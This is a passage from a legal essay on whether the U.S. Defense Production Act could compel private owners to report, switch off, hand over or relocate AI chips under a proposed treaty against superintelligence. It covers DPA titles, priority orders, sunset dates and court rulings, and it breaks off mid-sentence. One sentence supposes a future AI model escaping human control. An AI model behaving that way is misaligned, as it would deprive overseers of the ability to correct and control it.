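# Can the Defense Production Act Be Used to Seize or Relocate AI Chips Already in Private Hands?

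## The Defense Production Act and the AI chips it might be asked to move

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a U.S. law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government make a company fill a defense order before its other work, direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go, and lend or spend money to expand production. Presidents have used it for missiles, vaccines and baby formula. Until 1953 it also let the President requisition private property, which means forcing the owner to give it up in return for payment.

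AI accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models, such as data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Some people who fear where AI is heading want governments to gather these chips, including ones that companies already own and use, at sites that inspectors can monitor. In the United States, that would mean removing chips from private data centers, and the DPA is an obvious statute to try. Its requisition title is gone, so the authority would have to come from the remaining provisions, which deal mostly with orders, supplies and money. Some of their wording is broad enough that a government in a hurry might try to stretch it.

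### Why gather chips that already exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction, published a detailed plan of this kind in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Checking these limits requires knowing where the chips are and what they are running, so the treaty also covers hardware.

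A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit format. Sixteen of them, running at half that peak, manage about 1.6 × 10^16, which takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An owner who stays under the cluster threshold could therefore break the ban, but only very slowly. The threshold may have to fall over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability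 by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about five chips could match today's 16 after one year, and fewer than two could after two years. Lowering the threshold to match would bring many more owners into the program. The draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into better algorithms.

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate and inventory its covered clusters and consolidate them into declared facilities. It would hand over a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body.

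Scher and colleagues argue that a government should track existing chips as well as new ones, even if new chips will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. They expect some owners to refuse to submit their chips voluntarily, and they expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding hardware. They add that gathering the chips would make them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

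The case for moving chips is weaker than the case for finding them. Scher and colleagues say that consolidating chips might be unnecessary if they had secure remote monitoring built in, and suppose that such mechanisms need another two to five years of development. They do not ask governments to take ownership of the chips. A large data center could stay where it is, in private hands, under inspection. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, with the owner using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

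The draft discusses American law only briefly. It suggests that consolidation "might run through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause", which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The clause does not itself authorize the government to take property, though. That power must come from elsewhere, normally a statute. Congress also legislated in the draft's own precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 to bind private companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

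### One data center, one warehouse and the legal acts between them

A hypothetical data center holds 100,000 accelerators, each treated here as equal to one H100. Customers rent 80,000 of them, another 10,000 are connected in racks but idle, and 10,000 are still in crates. A finance company owns all of them and borrowed to buy them, so its lenders hold liens, which are claims they can enforce against the chips if the loan isn't repaid. A separate cloud firm operates the site. A distributor across town has 20,000 more unsold accelerators in a warehouse. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, all 120,000 are worth about $3.75 billion.

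Both places are far above the treaty's threshold. The warehouse counts because its chips are stored together, even though none are running. Moving the chips would involve several steps, and a lawyer would want to find the authority for each.

1. Locate the chips. The data center is easy, since a site of this size shows in its buildings and its power draw, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Crates in a warehouse draw no power. To find those, officials would need sales records or a legal duty on owners to report, and perhaps a right to enter and count.

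2. Stop their use. For the 80,000 rented chips, this means an order to the cloud firm that makes it break its contracts with customers. For the idle and crated chips it means an order not to start. Nobody's title changes.

3. Take possession or title. The cloud firm has possession, the finance company has title and the lenders have their liens, so a government that wanted everything would have to deal with all of them. It might settle for less, such as possession for a limited time, and leave ownership alone.

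4. Transport them. Someone has to disconnect the racks, drain the cooling, pack and drive. If the government has no staff for this it must hire people or compel them. It also needs a destination with space and electricity, and the treaty's drafters concede that countries might have to build more capacity first.

5. Hold them. Custody could last for decades under the treaty, and somebody pays for storage, insurance and guards. If the owners keep remote access, somebody has to run the machines too.

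6. Destroy them. Under the draft an owner could not scrap even a broken accelerator without supervision and a certificate. For the finance company destruction is a total loss, and it wipes out the lenders' security as well.

The power to take one of these steps does not include the power to take the next. A health inspector, for example, can close a restaurant without acquiring its ovens. The steps needed also differ from chip to chip. Under the treaty, the data center's chips may need only the first two, with inspectors on site, while the distributor's stock is more likely to be moved.

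### Seven titles in 1950, three today

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, about ten weeks after the Korean War began, modeling it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Under those Acts, the federal government had run much of American industry during the Second World War. Most of the powers had lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration wanted many of them back. The original DPA covered matters ranging from requisition to wage ceilings and consumer credit, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Neenan and Nicastro's (2023) history for the Congressional Research Service.

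| Title in the 1950 Act | Subject | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force, subject to the sunset date |
| II | Authority to requisition | Ended June 30, 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | In force, subject to the sunset date |
| IV | Price and wage stabilization | Ended April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Ended April 30, 1953 |
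| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Ended June 30, 1953 |
| VII | General provisions | Mostly in force subject to the sunset date; a few sections are permanent |

Congress let four of the Act's titles expire in 1953 and formally repealed them in 2009. One of them, enacted in 1950, had given the government the power to take property. In 1953 Congress renewed the separate power to prioritize orders and allocate supplies, which is in Title I. Anyone who argues that Title I also authorizes seizing chips from a data center has to explain why Congress put the power to take property in its own title and then let it expire.

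Title I gives the government two main tools. A priority order, also called a rated order, requires a supplier to accept an order and fill it before its other business. An allocation order reserves, limits or redirects materials, services or facilities. Most of the argument about AI chips is about how far these two powers extend.

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments, but not force the finance company to sell. Even if the company were willing, Title III would be a poor fit, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things that defense needs, and buying working chips to retire them would reduce that supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cap on the DPA Fund's unspent yearly balance at $750 million, a fifth of the value of the chips in the example. Purchases and similar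 aid above $50 million for any one industrial shortfall also need an act of Congress, unless an emergency waiver applies. Title III does let the government install equipment in private industrial plants, but this gives it no right to remove the owner's machines.

Title VII contains the definitions and the sunset clause, and it lets the government demand information from businesses. It also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives those agreements some protection from antitrust law. Cloud firms might use such an agreement to coordinate a consolidation they had all accepted, but it would not bind a firm that stayed out, which is the case the treaty's drafters worry about most. The title's best-known power, over foreign takeovers of American companies, does not apply to chips that remain in American ownership.

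Congress gave nearly all of these powers to the President, who has delegated much of that authority. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides the Title I powers among cabinet departments by subject. The Secretary of Energy is responsible for energy, the Secretary of Transportation for civil transportation, and the Secretary of Commerce for everything the order does not assign to someone else, including accelerators. Commerce exercises its power through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the rules in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An attempt to empty the example data center under Title I could therefore involve Commerce for the chips, Transportation for the trucks, and Energy if the plan included cutting or redirecting the power supply. A President could change this division with a new order, but no executive order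 can give a department more power than the Act gives the President.

According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Defense Production Act is meant to ensure that domestic industry can supply what defense requires. Congress has since expanded "national defense" to include disasters and terrorism, but the Act's aim has not changed. Collecting AI chips to keep them from running would work against that aim. This is a reason to doubt that the Act can be used this way, though its purpose alone does not determine what the text of Title I permits.

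### The sunset date

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it more than fifty times. Renewals used to last for years. The one passed in 2018 extended the Act to September 30, 2025, but Congress did not renew it by that date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts the lapse in October and November 2025 as one of at least two in forty years. Congress revived the DPA on November 12, 2025, through a spending act, *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which extended it until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended it again, to September 30, 2026.

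The latest extension, of 72 days, is shorter still. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, as published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a) of the DPA. President Trump signed the act on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A treaty program that began on October 1 and used its full 120 days would have continued for nearly seven weeks after its legal basis expired.

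As of December 8, 2026, Congress had not passed another extension of the DPA. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported the day before that negotiators had ended the weekend without a funding deal. House leaders then introduced a stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), whose first division would fund the government until March 19, 2027. That division would not by itself extend the DPA, because section 717(a) sets the Act's expiration date and Congress has to change it separately. Congress could do so in another part of the stopgap or in the year's defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as it did in the defense bills for fiscal 2019 and 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, the Senate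 wanted to combine the two bills and the House wanted to keep them apart. H.R. 7688, a reform bill that a House committee approved in April, would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031.

If the sections expire, no official can issue new orders under them. Section 717(c) of the DPA lets the government carry out contracts, commitments and other obligations "entered into" before the Act ends, so a chip distributor that accepted a rated order in November still has a binding contract in January. It is less clear whether the distributor must still serve that contract ahead of other customers, since that priority comes from Title I, which would have expired. The case for enforcing an existing allocation order is weaker still, because the order is a command, and "entered into" is an odd way to describe receiving a command.

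Some consequences outlast the Act. Under section 109 of title 1 of the US Code, penalties incurred before a temporary statute expires remain enforceable, so a firm that defied an order in November could still face prosecution. Section 707 of the DPA, which shields companies from liability for complying with an order, is permanent, so the cloud firm in the example would keep that defense if it had cut off its customers under a valid order.

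Congress can also repair a lapse in the DPA retroactively. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and Neenan and Nicastro note that Congress backdated the renewal to the day of expiry. Backdating works fairly well for paperwork and contracts, but much less well for an order telling a company to keep its chips switched off. The company may turn them on during the lapse, and the Constitution bars Congress from making that a crime after the fact.

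## Whether restricting AI hardware counts as national defense

Nearly every Title I order must be one the President deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress defined "national defense", so officials who want to remove the chips from a data center need a reason that fits that definition, even though any effort to prevent a catastrophe might count as national defense in everyday speech.

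### What the definition covers

Section 702 of the DPA, found in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, lists the programs that count as national defense. They include military and energy production, stockpiling, space, homeland security, and military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, plus "any directly related activity". The definition also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress expanded the list over decades. In 1982 it included only military and atomic energy programs, foreign military aid, stockpiling, space and directly related activity.

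Military production is the part of the Act's definition of national defense that most easily covers AI chips, since the armed forces buy and use computers. Homeland security, which Congress added in 2009, is narrower than it sounds. The Act gives four examples, all concerning terrorism: preventing attacks, reducing vulnerability to them, limiting the damage and recovering. The word "includes" leaves room for other efforts, but a court would probably expect them to resemble these four.

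The Act's definition of national defense has included protecting critical infrastructure since 2003. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health. Since 1994, the definition has also included emergency preparedness under title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Title VI covers preparing for hazards to civilians and limiting their effects, including natural disasters, accidents and man-caused events. The definition does not mention AI, dangerous technology or treaties.

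A cabinet secretary has to make the national defense finding in writing. Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that Executive Order 13603 lets agencies use Title I only for programs that one of three secretaries has found necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others. Commerce therefore could not use Title I to restrict chips for a civilian safety purpose until the Secretary of Homeland Security had made the finding.

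### Computing power for the military

Suppose the Defense Department needs 30,000 accelerators for weapons design and intelligence analysis, and no supplier can deliver them in time. The Act was written for this sort of problem. In a 1982 opinion on oil shortages, the Justice Department concluded that the President can direct a material to defense agencies or their contractors when demand exceeds supply, when suppliers are unwilling or unable to sell, or when normal channels are too slow.

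The best objection is that a defense need justifies taking only the chips that would meet it. A need for 30,000 chips does not justify taking all 120,000 in the earlier example, and chips locked in storage do not meet the need at all. Officials might reply that stockpiling is also national defense and call the storage site a strategic reserve of computing power. But a reserve makes sense only if someone intends to use it. Accelerators age quickly, so a plan to keep them switched off for decades would be hard to present as saving them for the army.

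### Keeping chips from a dangerous private project

Now suppose a customer renting part of the data center is training a model that officials believe could help attackers shut down the power grid. Protecting the grid from a cyberattack is critical infrastructure protection in ordinary English, no matter who builds the tool. If terrorists are likely to use the model, keeping it from them is also an effort to prevent an attack.

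Title I has also been read to allow restrictions. The House committee that reported the original bill in 1950 described orders that would stop or reduce production of any item, ban the use of a material for a particular purpose, or prevent excessive inventories. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted that passage in 1982 as evidence of how broad the power is.

But the same opinion, like Neenan and Nicastro, treats the Act as a way to secure supply. On that reading, the 1950 restrictions served to conserve materials. A ban on nickel in car trim leaves more nickel for jet engines, but an order to switch off accelerators doesn't make more of them available to anyone. A Senate committee also warned in 1952 against using the section for purposes, "however meritorious, which bear no relation to national defense".

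The civilian uses that Levin describes were also about supply. To get goods sooner after the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, some of them to build housing and restore electrical systems.

Supporters of a restriction can answer that section 101(a) does not require an increase in supply, and that Congress listed "protection" of infrastructure alongside "restoration". Removing a threat to infrastructure is one way to protect it. This reading is reasonable but untested, and it is strongest when there is a specific threat to a specific system. It is much weaker if the worry is that some future model might escape human control, because officials could not then name the attacker or the infrastructure at risk.

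The government could strengthen its case by reassigning the suspect project's computing time to the Defense Department or to companies defending the grid. Such an order would both restrict the project and supply computing for defense. It would not reduce the amount of AI computing in the country.

### Removing chips from use to honor a treaty

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would control chips because of how they might be used years from now. A President who accepts the drafters' warning of human extinction can argue that all critical infrastructure is at stake and that complying with the treaty protects it. Section 702's reference to foreign nations does not help this argument much, because it covers military or infrastructure assistance, and switching off American chips provides neither to another country.

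The objection about supply is strongest here, because the program would aim to take working hardware out of use. It would also cover an owner of 17 H100s who is doing nothing dangerous. A lawyer would have to explain how moving those chips is "directly related" to protecting, for example, the water system.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s, when the United States joined the International Energy Program, whose members agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Although the DPA already let the President allocate materials, including oil, Congress wrote a separate provision for making American companies send oil to other members, section 251 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in 1982 that only this provision authorized the President to do so. To impose a rule under section 251, the President had to send Congress a finding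 that the treaty required it and declare an international supply emergency. The program's own emergency system also had to be active, and no rule could last more than twelve months.

This history suggests that Congress expects to be asked when an international agreement requires control over private goods. The government's lawyers could use the same history to argue the opposite. Congress may have made section 251 exclusive because it thought officials would otherwise rely on other statutes, including the DPA, and it has passed no exclusive law for chips. But the oil program sent fuel to countries that were short of it, so it is a weak precedent for putting a product out of use.

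### The civilian-market finding

Some Title I orders need more than a link to national defense. Under section 101(b), in the U.S. Code's *§ 4511. Priority in contracts and orders*, the President must make a further finding before using the section's powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on Title I in general, but the text requires the finding only for controls on general distribution. An order for the distributor's 20,000 chips would probably not need it, but a program that gathered every cluster larger than 16 H100s almost certainly would.

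The President must first find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. That finding is fairly easy to make while buyers are waiting months for accelerators. But if the goal is to take the chips out of use, the President would be in the awkward position of restricting them on the grounds that they are essential to defense.

The President must also find that meeting defense requirements for the material without the controls would significantly dislocate its normal distribution to civilians, enough to cause appreciable hardship. The House report on the 1953 amendment gave nickel as its example. The armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the national stockpile were about to take more than half of that year's supply, so the committee wanted the government to be able to distribute the rest fairly. *After the EPAA*, a 1981 law journal article, likewise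 treated the power over civilian oil distribution as a way to relieve hardship caused by defense programs.

Suppose manufacturers sell a million accelerators a year and the military needs 600,000 of them. If the government does nothing more, the richest cloud firms buy the remaining 400,000 and hospitals get none. The President could make the finding and ration the 400,000. Under the treaty, by contrast, the military would need no extra chips. Civilians could have the whole million, and the only dislocation would come from the government taking chips away.

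So the finding is very hard to make honestly when the government wants a product to be used less. Officials would have to argue that a defense "requirement" for a material can include a requirement that nobody use it. The finding would be a little easier to make for a program that gave some chips to the military and retired others. If the military did need 600,000 chips, the finding could support controls on how civilians shared the rest, but it would not justify retiring some of them.

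Presidents have made the finding in a sentence. In March 2020 President Trump found that protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources for fighting COVID-19 met the criteria of section 101(b), and let the Secretary of Health and Human Services identify more. He made the same finding for elemental phosphorus and glyphosate weedkillers in February 2026, in the White House's *Executive Order 14387* (2026). According to Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026), that order let the Agriculture Department direct production and control distribution if necessary. These examples suggest that the finding is easy to make, but both orders were meant to secure supplies, so neither tested whether section 101(b) can support a cut in supply.

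Section 101(c) separately allows priorities and allocations that maximize domestic energy supplies, and it requires neither a defense finding nor the finding in section 101(b). Because data centers use a great deal of electricity, an official might propose turning them off to save power. The President would still have to find that the materials being allocated were scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy, and idle accelerators seem unlikely to be essential to either.

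### How far presidents have stretched the term

The government has interpreted "national defense" broadly enough to cover the weedkiller glyphosate. The order on phosphorus and glyphosate makes a reasonably strong military case for phosphorus, which is used in smoke and incendiary devices and in making semiconductors, but its case for glyphosate rests largely on farming. The Biden administration had already used Title I of the Act during the 2022 infant formula shortage.

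The energy determinations of 2026 were larger in scale, but they did not compel anyone to act. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) lists five that President Trump signed on April 20, covering the power grid, large energy projects, coal, petroleum and natural gas. In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-11* (2026), he called petroleum production, refining and logistics central to defense readiness because the armed forces run on fuel. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-12* (2026), on natural gas, also covers export terminals, partly on the ground that American allies need secure energy.

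All five rest on section 303, part of Title III. Northey and Marshall (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes War Powers To Juice Fossil Energy, Grid* that a White House official said the Energy Department needed them to spend money from the 2025 budget law. A company that disliked the terms could turn the money down.

In a June 11 munitions determination published in the Federal Register (2026), President Trump found that bottlenecks in the munitions industry might pose a direct threat to national defense and authorized the Secretary of War to arrange voluntary agreements among companies under section 708. The determination involves neither Title III money nor Title I compulsion.

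The one real use of compulsion in the energy campaign came in March 2026, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the oil company Sable Offshore to restart a California pipeline system that had been shut since a 2015 spill. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) justified the order partly by U.S. forces' dependence on foreign oil. This is the closest recent parallel to a chip order, because Wright told a private owner what to do with equipment it already had. But he told it to produce more, and the statutory definition of national defense explicitly includes energy production.

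### How much courts defer

California sued but lost the initial ruling. On August 19, 2026, Judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the pipeline could keep running and that the order overrides conflicting state law, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He wrote that the Act gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry", in a passage quoted by the trade blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

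The ruling supports a chip order less than it appears to. Wilson was refusing a preliminary injunction, and in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, Goldberg (2026) expected further litigation over such orders. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, *State of California v. Wright*, the government had also defended the restart as a way to maximize energy supplies. That justification, unlike national defense, is not available for chips.

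The executive branch claims even more deference. Ten days before Wright's order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that courts probably cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets people challenge agency decisions, to review a finding of necessity. Section 101(a) covers whatever the President "shall deem necessary or appropriate". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that similar words about dismissing CIA employees gave judges no standard to apply.

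That comparison is imperfect because the CIA statute referred to the "interests of the United States", which can mean almost anything, while Congress defined "national defense" in section 702. A judge might well accept the President's word that an oil shortage hurts the navy, since that is a factual judgment. But whether honoring an AI treaty falls within the definition is a question of statutory interpretation, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself acknowledged that courts must look for a statute's best reading.

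Judges have enforced definitions of this kind against the military. *Renewable NW v. Hegseth* concerned the Defense Department's review of construction projects. The court noted that Congress had explicitly defined an unacceptable risk to national security, wrote that the department's review "is not a black box", and granted a preliminary injunction.

*The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026) explains that courts can set aside an agency's decision if the stated reason is a pretext, although challengers usually need strong evidence of bad faith to look beyond the agency's own record. Officials' public statements can supply that evidence. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on five offshore wind projects, citing national security, and judges let all five resume. In another case outside the DPA, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for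 the Northern District of California described the government's record for labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk as "slim".

The Supreme Court can be more forgiving. McPherson notes that the majority in *Trump v. Hawaii* accepted the security rationale for the first Trump administration's travel ban because there was some evidence for it. An order from the Secretary of Commerce would also be easier to challenge than one from the President, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the President personally.

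If officials openly cited a treaty as their reason for taking the chips, the dispute would mainly be over whether that reason fits the Act's definition of national defense. If they claimed a military need after months of speeches about slowing AI down, the chips' owners would cite those speeches as evidence that the need was a pretext. A written Defense Department request for a specific number of chips, with a data center ready to run them, would answer both objections, but those chips would stay in use.

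## Priority orders: what the government can make a supplier sell

Congress wrote section 101(a)(1) of the DPA for cases where a department needs a particular quantity of something by a particular date. The provision, printed in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President put defense contracts ahead of a company's other business. Because a company could otherwise avoid that duty by refusing the contract, the President can also require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept such contracts.

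In a priority order, the government acts as a customer that orders something, pays for it and takes delivery. This is therefore much milder than a seizure, but officials can use it only to get what the law requires someone to sell.

### How an ordinary order becomes a rated one

The DPAS rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade* (2025), require every rated order to include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates.

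The rating begins with DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. A symbol after the letters identifies the program that needs the goods, such as A1 for military aircraft or A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment. The symbol does not affect priority, so DO-A1 and DO-A7 orders rank equally. Commerce can also issue a directive that outranks any rating.

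Only some buyers can use ratings. Commerce has authorized certain other departments, including Defense, to rate orders for approved programs. A private company can use a rating if it has received a rated order or has specific permission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* (2026) requires a company that receives a rated order to pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. For example, a company building a navigation system under a DO-A3 rating must also buy the semiconductors for it under DO-A3. Ratings are optional on small purchases that would arrive on time without one.

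Suppose the Defense Department orders a computing cluster from a server company under a DO-A7 rating, for delivery in the spring. The server company needs 15,000 accelerators by March 15 and orders them, with the same rating, from the distributor in the earlier example. The distributor has 20,000 chips but has promised 12,000 of them to a cloud company, so it can fill only 8,000 of the rated order from free stock. It must take the other 7,000 from the cloud company's order, even if those chips are packed and ready to ship. If the manufacturer could send 7,000 more chips by March 10, the cloud company would keep its full order, because a supplier has to change its schedule only when it could not otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date.

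For 90 days after using its inventory, the distributor may place its own DO order to replace the 15,000 chips, and the manufacturer has to put that order ahead of unrated orders. Much of the delay would then fall on companies that had never dealt with the distributor.

### Deadlines, payment and penalties

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, and must explain any rejection in writing. For an emergency preparedness order that carries the required notice, the buyer can demand an answer within six hours if a hazard, such as a cyberattack on the power grid, has already struck, or within twelve hours if one is imminent.

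The supplier cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or attach different conditions. The buyer must meet the supplier's regular terms of sale and payment. At the prices used earlier, 15,000 accelerators cost about $470 million, so the department would need the money in its budget before it could use this power on a large scale.

Under section 103 of the DPA, a company that willfully refuses a valid rated order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about a third of the price of one H100, though Congress could raise it. The possibility of prison is a better deterrent, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

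Customers who lose their place in the queue may want to sue the supplier. Section 707 protects the supplier from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that this defense could cover late airliner deliveries during the Vietnam War, although officials had asked for military priority only informally. But the section does not make the government pay anyone's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gave manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange no right to have the government reimburse their settlement payments to veterans. The cloud company that lost 7,000 chips would probably have no claim against the distributor, and the Act gives it none against the government.

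### When a supplier can refuse

A supplier must refuse some orders. If it cannot deliver by the required date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot use its ordinary commercial orders to justify a delay. It must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with DO or DX orders it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with accepted DX orders. If it receives more equally ranked orders in one day than it can fill, it must accept those with the earliest delivery dates and offer the other buyers later dates.

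Apart from these scheduling rules, section 700.13(c) gives a supplier five grounds on which it may refuse, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

1. The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
2. The buyer wants "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed".
3. The supplier makes, buys or provides the item "only for the supplier's own use", and has filled no orders for it in the two years before the rated order arrived. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the portion of its production, that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater.
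4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the U.S. government.
5. Accepting or performing the order would violate another regulation, order or official action that Commerce has issued under the DPA or under the Selective Service Act and related laws.

All five come after the words "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The rule has no criteria for when Commerce may do this.

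The own-use ground protects a company's tools. A bakery sells bread, so the government cannot normally use a rated order to buy its ovens. The two-year limit matters for technology companies that design accelerators for their own data centers and sell a few to outsiders. If such a company made 200,000 accelerators in the past two years and sold 10,000 of them, it would have to accept rated orders for at least 10,000. Those sales were 5 percent of production, so it might have to accept more if its output grew.

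It is less clear whether a firm that has sold old chips can be made to sell new ones under a priority order. A cloud firm that resold 2,000 worn-out accelerators last year would argue that current-generation chips are a different item, which it has never sold. The government would answer that both are data-center GPUs.

### What a rated order could get in the example

The distributor's business is selling accelerators, so it cannot refuse the order on either the "not supplied" ground or the own-use ground. As long as the buyer pays and the date is feasible, it has to sell its stock. The government can also order chips that have not been made yet. A rated order to an American chip company would move the government to the front of the queue, and the rating would pass down to American suppliers of memory, circuit boards and cooling equipment. The rating would not bind foreign factories, which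 produce much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

Computing time may be the most useful thing the government could order. The cloud firm already rents out 80,000 accelerators, so it could hardly refuse on the grounds that it doesn't offer the service. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses its priority power for defense purchases that include software and IT services. If the Defense Department needed 30,000 accelerators for six months, the cloud firm could supply the 10,000 that are connected but idle and divert the other 20,000 from its commercial customers. At an assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour, the department would pay about $263 million, while buying the chips would cost over $900 million. The chips could stay where they are, and the finance company would still own them.

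The same power is nearly useless for taking chips out of operation. The DPAS rules forbid a buyer to order more than it needs or to demand delivery earlier than it needs it. A department that rented 30,000 accelerators and left them switched off would struggle to show that it needed them. Buying up a distributor's stock would not reduce the number of chips in private hands for long, because the distributor could use a rating to replace them.

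Moving hardware also takes people, but section 101(a)(1) excludes "contracts of employment", so no rated order can make a technician take a job or stay in one. The government could still place a rated order with a company that dismantles data centers, and the company would have to find the staff. Trucking comes under the Transportation Department's version of the rules, which has slightly different grounds for refusal.

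A cloud firm that objected to military work could also argue that the government is refusing to meet its regular terms, if those terms ban certain uses and the government will not accept the ban. Almost exactly this dispute arose in early 2026.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth had directed in January that all Defense Department AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened that if it did not, they would declare the company a supply chain risk and invoke the DPA to use its software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use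 of AI by Military* (2026).

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out the next day that the Pentagon might have wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, or might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused.

The government could argue that an order for Claude without the contractual limits was for the same product on different terms, since the model's weights and abilities would be the same. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that it offered Claude to no one without them. Charlie Bullock, who had written earlier on how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the government might have a slight advantage, mainly because of the broad wording of the allocation power in section 101(a)(2). The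 priority power helps the government less, since a supplier can normally insist on its regular terms.

Forced retraining would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have argued that retraining counts as a service under the Act, whose definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compared the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The comparison is imperfect, since the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the DPA expressly empowers the government to compel companies. Forced retraining would also have raised a free-speech question if a company's choices about how its model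 answers are a form of expression.

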